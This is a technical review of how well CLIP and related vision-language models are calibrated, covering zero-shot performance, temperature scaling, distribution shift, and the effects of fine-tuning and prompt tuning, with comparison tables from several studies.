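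Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested the claim on many more models: 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. Some of the zero-shot models were trained on WIT and others on subsets of 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. The test images came from ImageNet and shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

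Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. When they plotted calibration error against accuracy, models trained on WIT and models trained on LAION tended to form separate clusters. Models trained on different LAION subsets could have similar accuracy but quite different calibration. Those trained on 80 million image-text pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet alone.

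*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), a later and larger study by the same researchers, lets us compare training sets with the same type of image encoder. The figures below are ECEs on test sets, most of which are shifted versions of ImageNet, before and after temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet images. ViT-L/14 is the larger of the two encoders.

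| Training data | Pairs | ViT-B/16, before | ViT-B/16, after | ViT-L/14, before | ViT-L/14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | 400 million | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The first three rows have the same number of pairs, yet before scaling the ECE of the LAION model is more than twice that of the WIT model with either encoder. After scaling, the difference almost disappears. As far as ECE can show, the LAION models' confidence was therefore no worse at separating likely successes from likely failures, and a single temperature was enough to correct its overall level. The original CLIP's good reputation is partly due to luck, because its temperature happened to suit its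 accuracy on these test sets and left scaling almost nothing to correct.

The effect of the amount of pretraining data is less clear than that of its source. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs left the smaller encoder's ECE unchanged and lowered the larger one's from 0.17 to 0.11. Levine and colleagues compared the same two LAION collections on three other datasets with three encoders, and ECE fell in every case, for example from 6.68% to 3.17% for ViT-L/14.

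Very small training collections seem to harm calibration. Levine and colleagues measured ECEs of about 27% for two CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on only 12 and 15 million pairs. The encoder is unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI's ResNet-50 version had an ECE of 8% on the shifted ImageNet sets. But the small collections also differ from WIT in content, so size is not the only possible cause.

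Developers often filter out image-text pairs with bad captions, which usually makes a model more accurate but does not reliably improve its calibration. Filtering CommonPool, another web collection, with an existing CLIP model raised the ECE before scaling from 0.06 to 0.11 for the smaller encoder and from 0.03 to 0.08 for the larger one. After scaling, the ECEs for the filtered and unfiltered versions differed by at most 0.01, so here too the training data mainly changed the level of confidence.

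Prompts had a much smaller effect. In their first comparison, Tu and colleagues reported that five WIT models were less accurate with one prompt per class than with 80 but had a lower calibration error, as the geometry of averaging would predict. In the later study, which gives figures for two of the encoders, each encoder's ECE is the same to two decimal places with one prompt as with 80. Several sets of prompts written by large language models made CLIP slightly more accurate, but none lowered the ECE, and one raised it by 0.02 with both encoders.

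These averages mostly cover everyday objects. On specialised tasks, zero-shot CLIP can be far less accurate, and its confidence does not always fall with its accuracy. Radford and colleagues found it weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, a 2026 paper on prompt tuning, reports an average ECE of 5.38% over 11 datasets for its zero-shot baseline, with individual values from 2.01% to 14.76%. The highest ECE was on a dataset where the classifier's accuracy was only 23.67%.

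### One temperature for many datasets

Temperature scaling on clean images worked better under shift for CLIP models than it had in the 2019 experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, where the results were disappointing. Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature to each model on half of the ImageNet validation images, then tested the models on the other half and on the shifted sets. (Papers call ImageNet the in-distribution data here, although a zero-shot model has never trained on it as a task.) The fitted temperatures lowered the CLIP models' calibration error on shifted data too. After scaling, the zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including the fine-tuned CLIP models.

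One of their examples is ImageNet-A, where scaling reduced the error of CLIP models but did not clearly help the other models. The creators of ImageNet-A filtered it against ResNet-50s, which favours models unlike ResNet-50s, so the same ordering on ImageNet-R and other sets is better evidence.

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 image-text models, including some that are not versions of CLIP. Before scaling, some ordinary ImageNet classifiers had a lower ECE than the image-text models. After scaling, the image-text models' average ECE dropped to 0.05, while the ImageNet classifiers' average rose to 0.15. Scaling could have raised the classifiers' ECE if they were underconfident on clean images, as EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was.

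The images used to fit the temperature did not need to show the same classes as the test images. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 considerably reduced the ECE of the image-text models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Temperatures also transferred between broad classes such as "bag" and narrow ones such as "backpack", and from one set of prompts to another. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit a temperature, which is fewer than one per class for ImageNet. Tu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on artificial images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using one image per class. This cut the average ECE on four groups of classes from ImageNet-Sketch from 0.17 to 0.07, though it was still 0.12 for one group, made up of living things.

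Levine and colleagues had proposed the same idea a year earlier. They fitted one temperature for each CLIP model on ImageNet, with a single prompt, and used it unchanged on other tasks. For comparison, they also fitted a separate temperature with labelled images from each test task. These are some of their average ECEs over three datasets, in per cent:

| Encoder | Training data | No correction | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the test task |
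|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million pairs (YFCC15M) | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million pairs (CC12M) | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |

The borrowed temperature reduced calibration error for every model, but the remaining error was roughly two to three times as large as with the task's own temperature. For two models, Levine and colleagues plotted ECE against temperature on tasks with 10 to 1,000 classes. Each model's best $T$ was similar across tasks, around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for the other. Both values are above 1, so the models were overconfident before scaling. With $T = 1.55$, the 0.95 confidence in "dog" from the earlier example becomes 0.87.

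One temperature works for both 10 and 1,000 classes, so confidence and accuracy fall roughly together as the number of classes grows. This also suggests why the correction still works under distribution shift. An ImageNet classifier has trained on ImageNet, so its confidence there reflects an accuracy that it does not reach on other datasets. For a zero-shot model, ImageNet is another unfamiliar dataset, so the error in its confidence there is more likely to resemble its error on other datasets. This explanation is an inference from the results, and none of these studies tested it directly.

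A model with a low average error can still fail badly on individual classes. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) studied conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of classes instead of one. The user chooses a threshold on labelled images so that the set contains the right class for, say, 90% of them. Sharma and Dutta chose the threshold on ordinary ImageNet images and applied it to shifted ones. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's sets still contained the right class for 86% of the images, but the rate was below 70% for 10 to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst ones. The classes that failed were mostly those with low accuracy on sketches, and CLIP's accuracy and confidence on photographs of the same classes barely predicted which ones would fail. ECE also pools all the classes, so CLIP could have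 a low ECE on ImageNet-Sketch and still fail on individual classes in the same way.

### Models trained with a sigmoid loss

SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP from Google, forms its probabilities differently. In place of the softmax over a whole batch, it makes a separate yes-or-no judgement about each image-text pair:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_k/\tau + b)}}$$

where $b$ is an offset that the model learns during training. The scores for different classes do not compete, so they need not add up to 1. If the values of $s_k/\tau + b$ for "dog" and "cat" are 1 and −2, the sigmoid scores are 0.73 and 0.12. If they are −4 and −7, because the picture shows neither animal, the scores are 0.018 and 0.001. A softmax over the same two numbers gives "dog" a confidence of 0.95 in both cases, since the difference is 3 each time.

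A confidence can therefore be read from SigLIP either as a softmax over the classes or as an independent score for each class, and a calibration result for one does not apply to the other. Sharma and Dutta used the softmax for most comparisons because their method needs probabilities that add up to 1. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of image-text models on museum collections, suggests that the independent scores could avoid distortion from the temperature and the list of classes, but leaves the test to future work. The training task still affects the independent scores, however. The offset $b$ adjusts to large training batches, where nearly every pairing of an image with a text is wrong, whereas in a task with ten classes one pairing in ten is right.

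Studies differ on how well calibrated SigLIP is. In the later study by Tu and colleagues, the larger of two SigLIP models was about as well calibrated as the CLIP model of similar size. Across test sets, most of them shifted, SigLIP's ECE was 0.07 before temperature scaling and 0.04 after, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for CLIP. *Language as a Label* (2025), which tested models on a small set of images of everyday postures, found SigLIP worse calibrated than two models trained with a softmax loss. But it used one temperature for all the models, which put SigLIP at a disadvantage because its scores were flatter than the others'. Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model, so their larger study is a better guide to SigLIP's calibration after temperature scaling. Neither study establishes how well calibrated the 2025 successor, SigLIP 2, is, because it adds further training objectives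 to the sigmoid loss.

### Why zero-shot models might be well calibrated

One explanation for CLIP's calibration starts with its contrastive loss, which is a negative log-likelihood and therefore a proper scoring rule. Minderer and colleagues note that minimizing such a loss with unlimited data guarantees perfect calibration, but that overfitting or an unsuitable model can break the guarantee in practice. Because CLIP trains on 400 million image-text pairs, it should come closer to this ideal than a network that trains on 50,000 images.

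The guarantee covers only the task that the loss defines, which for CLIP is matching images and texts within a batch, not naming objects in ImageNet, let alone in sketches. CLIP models that share this loss differ widely in calibration, which confirms that the loss alone does not ensure good calibration. A large training set and high accuracy do not ensure it either. The most accurate model in the later study by Tu and colleagues, which belongs to the more recent ViTamin family of image-text models, had an ECE of 0.21, and still 0.17 after temperature scaling.

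CLIP may also be well calibrated because it overfits very little. Guo and colleagues suggested that overconfidence builds up once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. CLIP is less likely to reach that point, because the wrong answers change with every batch and many captions are too vague to match with certainty. Radford and colleagues wrote that overfitting was not a major concern because the dataset was so large. The models trained on 12 and 15 million pairs were very poorly calibrated, which fits this explanation, since a small dataset is easier to memorise. But those models probably also learned poorer embeddings, and no study here varied the amount of overfitting while holding the data fixed.

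Research on fine-tuned CLIP often gives a third reason, the alignment between images and text that CLIP learns in pretraining. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit this alignment for the original model's sensible probabilities. They cite earlier work for the claim but do not test it, and they do not assume that the original CLIP is perfectly calibrated. Alignment explains why CLIP can classify at all, but as the example with two temperatures showed, two models can rank every class identically and still differ greatly in confidence.

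The last candidate explanation is specific to distribution shift. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn to rely on cues, such as a typical background, that predict the label in ImageNet photographs but not elsewhere. It then stays confident when the cue is present but no longer reliable. A zero-shot model was not trained on ImageNet labels, so it could not learn such cues from them. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP loses less accuracy under shift than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, which by itself leaves less room for overconfidence.

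Researchers have examined the source and quantity of the training data more thoroughly than the other factors, but mostly by comparing existing public models rather than training new ones. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet comes closest to testing the shortcut explanation, because the pretraining stays the same. In the first comparison by Tu and colleagues, the fine-tuned models were worse calibrated after temperature scaling than zero-shot models of similar accuracy. This fits the shortcut explanation, but fine-tuning also changes the loss, the amount of data and the overall level of confidence, so shortcuts are only one possible reason.

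## How full fine-tuning damages calibration under shift

Fully fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but far more overconfident on shifted images. In the most detailed measurements, the average ECE on five shifted test sets tripled even though accuracy on them hardly changed. The most likely cause is that training keeps enlarging the logits after the network has learned to classify its training images. This growth explains only part of the error, and changes in the network's features may explain some of the rest.

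### CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, compared several ways of fine-tuning a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Three of them came from earlier work:

- Standard fine-tuning adds a linear layer to the image encoder and trains both for 10 epochs with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct class. The text embeddings of the classes serve as the layer's starting weights, so training begins from the zero-shot classifier.
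- LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) starts with a random linear layer. It trains only that layer for 5 epochs, then the layer and the encoder together for another 5.
- FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") adds no layer. It goes on training both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss for 10 epochs, pairing each ImageNet image with a prompt that contains its class name.

The shifted figures in this table are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

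| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 59.9% | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 59.4% | 0.064 | 0.184 |

(Another table in the paper has slightly different accuracies for LP-FT, such as 82.2% on ImageNet.)

All three methods raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 to 14 points and changed accuracy on shifted data by less than 2 points, but they raised ECE on the shifted data to two to three times its zero-shot level. The change in accuracy on the shifted data is too small to explain that increase.

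The results of standard fine-tuning on each test set confirm this:

| Test set | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 71.7% | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7% | 70.1% | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0% | 44.0% | 0.097 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 52.6% | 0.078 | 0.275 |

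ImageNet-Sketch gives the cleanest comparison. The ECE tripled while accuracy changed by less than a point, and with 50,000 images, sampling noise is negligible. On ImageNet-V2, the fine-tuned model was almost 10 points more accurate than the zero-shot one but much worse calibrated. The mean ECE still rises from 0.068 to 0.198 when ImageNet-A is excluded because of the unusual way its creators chose its images.

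Calibration errors this large can only plausibly be overconfidence. For the fine-tuned model to be underconfident throughout ImageNet-A, its average confidence there would have to be 14%. If all of its error is overconfidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 90% on ImageNet and 79% on the shifted sets. Its confidence therefore falls by 11 points under shift, while its accuracy falls by 24. The same calculation for the zero-shot model gives an 8-point fall in confidence, close to its 10-point fall in accuracy.

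A test on held-out ImageNet images can miss the damage completely. LP-FT's ECE was slightly lower than the zero-shot model's on ImageNet but twice as high on shifted data. Higher accuracy doesn't require this damage, since two other training methods in the same study, Lipsum-FT and CaRot, kept ECE on shifted data below 0.10 and were at least as accurate on ImageNet.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from models like CLIP are better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. This is consistent with the results above, because fine-tuning can worsen a zero-shot model's calibration and still leave it better calibrated than a network that was never pretrained. Some encoders, such as DINOv2, have no zero-shot classifier to compare with because they were pretrained without text.

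### Other CLIP encoders

Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and with the larger ViT-L/14. The ECE on shifted data again rose to 2–3.5 times its zero-shot value.

| Encoder and training | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 59.8% | 42.5% | 0.062 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-50, standard fine-tuning | 76.2% | 42.0% | 0.098 | 0.280 |
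| ResNet-50, LP-FT | 76.3% | 41.6% | 0.104 | 0.327 |
| ResNet-50, FLYP | 76.2% | 42.7% | 0.052 | 0.213 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75.6% | 70.9% | 0.059 | 0.071 |
| ViT-L/14, standard or LP-FT | 85.3% | 66.0% | 0.099 | 0.204 |
| ViT-L/14, LP-FT or standard | 84.7% | 64.1% | 0.106 | 0.252 |
| ViT-L/14, FLYP | 86.2% | 71.4% | 0.073 | 0.147 |

Two rows for ViT-L/14 have double labels because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary table lists an ECE of 0.204 for standard fine-tuning and 0.252 for LP-FT, but the detailed table in the appendix has them the other way round. Under either reading, both methods roughly tripled the ECE and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 5 to 7 points.

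LP-FT cut the shifted ECE by a third on ViT-B/16 but raised it by a sixth on the ResNet-50, compared with standard fine-tuning. Because of the mix-up, LP-FT is better calibrated than standard fine-tuning on either two of the three encoders or only one, depending on which table is right. Either way, these results don't support recommending LP-FT as a general protection for calibration.

FLYP did less damage than standard fine-tuning on all three encoders, but its shifted ECE was still at least double the zero-shot value. Its contrastive loss may be why it did less damage. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and each batch held 512 images, so about 40% of images shared a batch with another image of the same class. The loss counts the other image's prompt as a wrong answer, so the model cannot match every image with certainty, which limits its confidence. But in the main experiment FLYP also used one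 third of the learning rate of standard fine-tuning, and smaller updates alone could have kept the model closer to its starting point.

### Conflicting statements about fine-tuned CLIP models

Tu and colleagues compared a wider set of public models, which should show whether the pattern is general, but their two papers on the comparison contradict each other. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* reports that CLIP models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, reports that fine-tuning consistently raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set.

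The second statement is almost certainly the intended one. In the first paper, the sentence appears under a heading about a trade-off between calibration and classification, and there is no trade-off if both improve. The extended version keeps the heading and reverses the sentence. It also covers 12 more fine-tuned models, but adding them is unlikely to have changed a consistent fall in calibration error into a consistent rise.

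Both papers also mention exceptions, in which a fine-tuned model was better calibrated than its zero-shot counterpart before temperature scaling. The choice of starting model could explain these exceptions. Zero-shot models trained on LAION data were worse calibrated than OpenAI's original CLIP models, so fine-tuning could do less damage to their calibration. Oh and colleagues started from a CLIP model with an ECE of only 0.074 on shifted data, so the tripling they measured is probably near the upper end of what fine-tuning does to CLIP models.

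The later study also tried different fine-tuning methods on four of OpenAI's models. FLYP increased calibration error, and LP-FT increased it slightly. Some of the public models were first fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, which has a much broader set of classes, and then on ImageNet. The extra step improved novel-class detection but not calibration.

### Growing logits

The cross-entropy loss rewards higher confidence on every training image that the network already classifies correctly. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

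$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. It therefore pushes the correct logit up and all the others down for as long as the correct class has a probability below 1, which is always.

Suppose a two-class network classifies a training image correctly, with a gap of 3 between the logits. The loss is 0.049. Doubling both logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.002. Guo and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain miscalibration in networks trained from scratch, and it could also operate in a fine-tuned CLIP model. CLIP's temperature limit caps the zero-shot model's logits, but the weights of a trainable linear layer have no such limit.

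Larger logits harm calibration more on shifted data than on ID data, even if they grow by the same factor on both. Doubling the logits of a perfectly calibrated two-class network raises its confidence from 0.982 to nearly 1 on images where the logits differed by 4, making it overconfident by 0.018. On images where they differed by 1, confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88, making it overconfident by 0.15. Shifted data contain more images with such small differences, so a fine-tuned model can look acceptable on ImageNet and be badly overconfident on sketches, even though nothing specific to sketches has gone wrong.

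When Oh and colleagues fitted a single temperature on ImageNet for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, its ECE under shift fell from 0.219 to 0.126, which left more than half of the error in place. If fine-tuning had only scaled up the logits by a common factor, that temperature would have corrected the model on shifted data too.

The closest observation of the process during training comes from Lv and colleagues, who followed a CLIP model epoch by epoch. They used MaPLe, a prompt-tuning method that trains prompt vectors for both encoders and leaves the original weights alone, on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs. After each epoch they measured accuracy, ECE and what they call the logit shift, the average absolute difference between the $N$ logits of the tuned model, $P_i$, and those of the original CLIP, $\hat{P}_i$:

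$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i - \hat{P}_i|$$

At first, accuracy rose quickly, the logits changed little, and ECE fell. Then accuracy on the training classes levelled off while the logits kept changing, and ECE began to rise. Late in training, ECE rose markedly, while accuracy barely changed on the training classes and declined on classes left out of training.

Growing logits would be expected to produce this sequence, but the logit shift measures any change in the logits, including when they shrink or swap places. Lv and colleagues also found that models were underconfident at some stages of training. They describe their evidence as illustrative rather than causal, and it comes from one dataset and a method that changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

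In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task. They trained networks to predict a molecule's energy together with a variance, which expresses how far off the prediction is likely to be. They pretrained the networks on 50,000 energies calculated with an approximate method and fine-tuned them on 5,000 more accurate ones. On test molecules from the same source as the training data, the variances became better calibrated during pretraining and progressively worse calibrated during fine-tuning. On the training molecules, they stayed about as well calibrated as before.

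Tolloso and colleagues think it plausible that the predicted variance shrinks along with the errors on the training molecules, and that the network then predicts similarly low variance for molecules on which its errors have not shrunk. This is the regression counterpart of growing logits. Because the task is predicting energies rather than classification, the result doesn't show how large the effect is in CLIP, but it does suggest that the timing is not specific to prompt tuning or to images.

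If the damage builds up late, shorter fine-tuning should avoid much of it. Tolloso and colleagues kept each network's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which the fine-tuned networks reached after one to three of 100 epochs. Oh and colleagues trained the encoder for 10 epochs in standard fine-tuning but only 5 in LP-FT, which may partly explain why LP-FT left ViT-B/16 better calibrated. Measuring ECE under shift after every epoch of full fine-tuning would show when the damage occurs.

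### Distorted features

Fine-tuning also changes the features, the numbers that the encoder passes to the final layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argued that it changes them in a lopsided way. Their theory concerns a simple linear network that computes $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and the vector $v$ is the final layer, or head. For a training set with inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, the derivative of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

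$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Because of the final factor $X$, $B$ changes only along directions spanned by the training inputs, so an input orthogonal to all of them keeps its pretrained features. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the new features of the training data and no longer fits the pretrained features that orthogonal inputs still have.

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the right answer is their sum, $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has already learned this sum as a feature, and the network multiplies it by a head weight that starts at 0. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the target 1. Linear probing keeps the feature and raises the head weight to 1, so the network is right on every input. Fine-tuning changes both, ending with the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$ and a head weight of 0.79. The network is still right on the training input, since 1.27 × 0.79 ≈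 1, but it outputs 0.79 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1.

The size of the error depends on how far the head starts from a good solution. If linear probing first brings the head to 1, the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing, which was the argument for linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT). Kumar and colleagues proved that, with perfect pretrained features and a randomly initialized head, the network makes errors outside the training directions throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove them.

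In experiments on ten shifted test sets, the accuracy of real networks followed the theory:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two shifted sets that closely imitate the original data. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using the shifted test images, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

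The experiments gave weaker support to the claim that fine-tuning leaves the features of shifted images unchanged. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose shifted images show different species from the training images, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far. Photographs of new species evidently share most of their visual directions with the training photographs, whereas the theory assumes shifted inputs at right angles to the training inputs. The prediction about LP-FT held up better, since LP-FT moved both kinds of features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

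These results all concern accuracy. The theory does not predict overconfidence, because distortion can make confidence either too high or too low. In the example above, fine-tuning makes the output on the unfamiliar input too small, so confidence would be too low if that output were a logit. If the head starts at 2 instead of 0, the output ends at 1.82, which is too large, and confidence would be too high.

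Starting from a good head does not prevent the damage to calibration either. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a randomly initialized head, and Oh and colleagues did so with a head made from text embeddings. The two models' accuracies differed by less than a point on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-R, the model with the random head got 52.4% right and the other got 70.1%. On ImageNet-A, they got 27.8% and 44.0%. The training settings differed in other ways too, but the gap fits well with the theory that fine-tuning from a random head distorts the pretrained features. Although the model with the text-embedding head avoided most of this loss of accuracy, its ECE still tripled.

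Fine-tuning may also teach CLIP shortcuts that fail outside ImageNet, such as relying on texture. Tu and colleagues tested this with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They measured the share of correct answers that matched the shape rather than the texture. For ViT-B/16, this share fell from 0.473 to 0.345 after standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, but only to 0.448 after fine-tuning with the contrastive loss.

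Greater reliance on texture can't be the main source of the overconfidence, though texture is a poor guide to sketches and a model that relies on it should do badly on them. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, ECE on ImageNet-Sketch was 0.085 for the zero-shot model and 0.254 after standard fine-tuning. It was 0.220 after fine-tuning with FLYP, which uses the contrastive loss and largely preserves CLIP's use of shape, so about four fifths of the rise remained.

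### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning disturbs the logits in another way when the training images cover only some of the classes the model must later recognise. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned it on half of the classes in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, and tested it on all the classes in the new style. Averaged over the two datasets, accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%. Accuracy on the absent classes, which the network had learned in pretraining, fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

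When Mai and colleagues restricted the network's choice to the absent classes, it still distinguished them at least as well as before fine-tuning. Its features had also improved. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest average feature got 50.5% of the absent-class images right after fine-tuning, up from 32.5%. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' results, because the absent-class images were in the same style as the fine-tuning images, and the network had adapted to that style.

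Fine-tuning had lowered the logits of the absent classes. An absent class is never the correct answer during fine-tuning, so $y_k$ is always 0 in its derivative $p_k - y_k$, and every step pushes its logit down. The steps are nearly the same for all absent classes, so their logits fall together and keep their order, but they end up below those of the fine-tuned classes.

Suppose the input is a sketch from a class that was absent from the fine-tuning data. The network assigns that class a logit of 6, another absent class 5 and a fine-tuned class 8, so it wrongly predicts the fine-tuned class with a confidence of 0.84. Adding 3 to the logits of all absent classes raises the first two to 9 and 8, while the fine-tuned class stays at 8. The network then predicts the correct class with a confidence of 0.58.

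Mai and colleagues applied such an offset, which they estimated without any images of the absent classes. One version of the estimate raised accuracy on the absent classes from 3.5% to 30.5% and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by only 1 point. Another raised accuracy on the absent classes to 54.0% but lowered it on the fine-tuned classes to 60.1%. The "calibration" in their title refers to this offset, and their results concern accuracy rather than the match between confidence and accuracy.

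The effect cannot explain the rise in ECE that Oh and colleagues measured, because they fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It matters when someone fine-tunes CLIP on a few classes and then adds more classes by writing new prompts or keeping old prompts. Temperature scaling would not help much in that case, because the network would make the same mistakes with a different confidence.

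## Calibration after prompt tuning and adapters

Prompt tuning and adapters leave CLIP's pretrained weights unchanged and train a small number of new parameters, but the model can still become less calibrated. CoOp, the simplest prompt-tuning method, roughly triples the calibration error on classes that were missing from its training images. On images of ImageNet classes in a new style, prompt tuning increases the error much less, and some methods don't increase it at all.

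### What the methods change

A prompt such as "a photo of a dog" enters CLIP's text encoder as a sequence of vectors. CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces the rest with 4 or 16 vectors that it learns from a few labelled images per class, typically 16. It trains them with the cross-entropy loss while CLIP's text and image encoders stay frozen. All classes share the learned vectors, so training also changes the text embeddings of classes that a user adds later.

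Several methods build on CoOp. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts the learned vectors to each image. MaPLe learns vectors for both encoders, so the image embeddings change too. ProDA learns a distribution of prompts instead of a single one. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC use the original CLIP as a reference during training to discourage the tuned model from drifting from it.

Adapters act on the embeddings that the encoders produce. CLIP-Adapter passes them through small extra layers and mixes the result with the original embeddings. TaskRes adds a learned offset to each class's text embedding.

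Prompt tuning and adapters can change CLIP's confidence a lot even though they train few parameters, because every logit depends on the embeddings and CLIP's low temperature magnifies small changes in similarity.

### Results on new classes

Researchers usually evaluate tuned prompts with a base-to-new test. They split a dataset's classes into a base half and a new half, tune on the base half, and measure accuracy and calibration separately on each. When tested on the new half, the model chooses only among the names of the new classes. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) both report results from this test on 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of car, aircraft, texture and satellite images.

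The new images have the same source and style as the training images, so the test measures the effect of new classes rather than distribution shift. It also differs from novel-class detection, because the model receives the names of the new classes and can classify the images correctly. The trained classes are not among the options, so the bias towards them that Mai and colleagues found cannot affect the result.

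The table shows mean ECEs in per cent for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Lv and colleagues tested five of the methods on the same 11 datasets.

| Method | Trained classes, Sharifdeen and colleagues | New classes, Sharifdeen and colleagues | New classes, Wang and colleagues | New classes, Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.58 | 4.43 | 4.43 | – |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 | 13.84 | – |
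| CoCoOp | 4.52* | 5.55* | 6.29 | 5.44 |
| MaPLe | 3.19* | 5.76 | 5.77 | 7.80 |
| ProDA | 4.02* | 9.03* | 4.27 | – |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 3.71 | 4.36 | 3.98 |
| ProGrad | 5.15* | 4.52* | 4.22 | 5.04 |
| PromptSRC | 4.26* | 4.57* | 3.84 | 4.29 |

Figures with an asterisk leave out ImageNet. On the remaining ten datasets, the zero-shot model's mean is 3.79% for the trained classes and 4.66% for the new ones.

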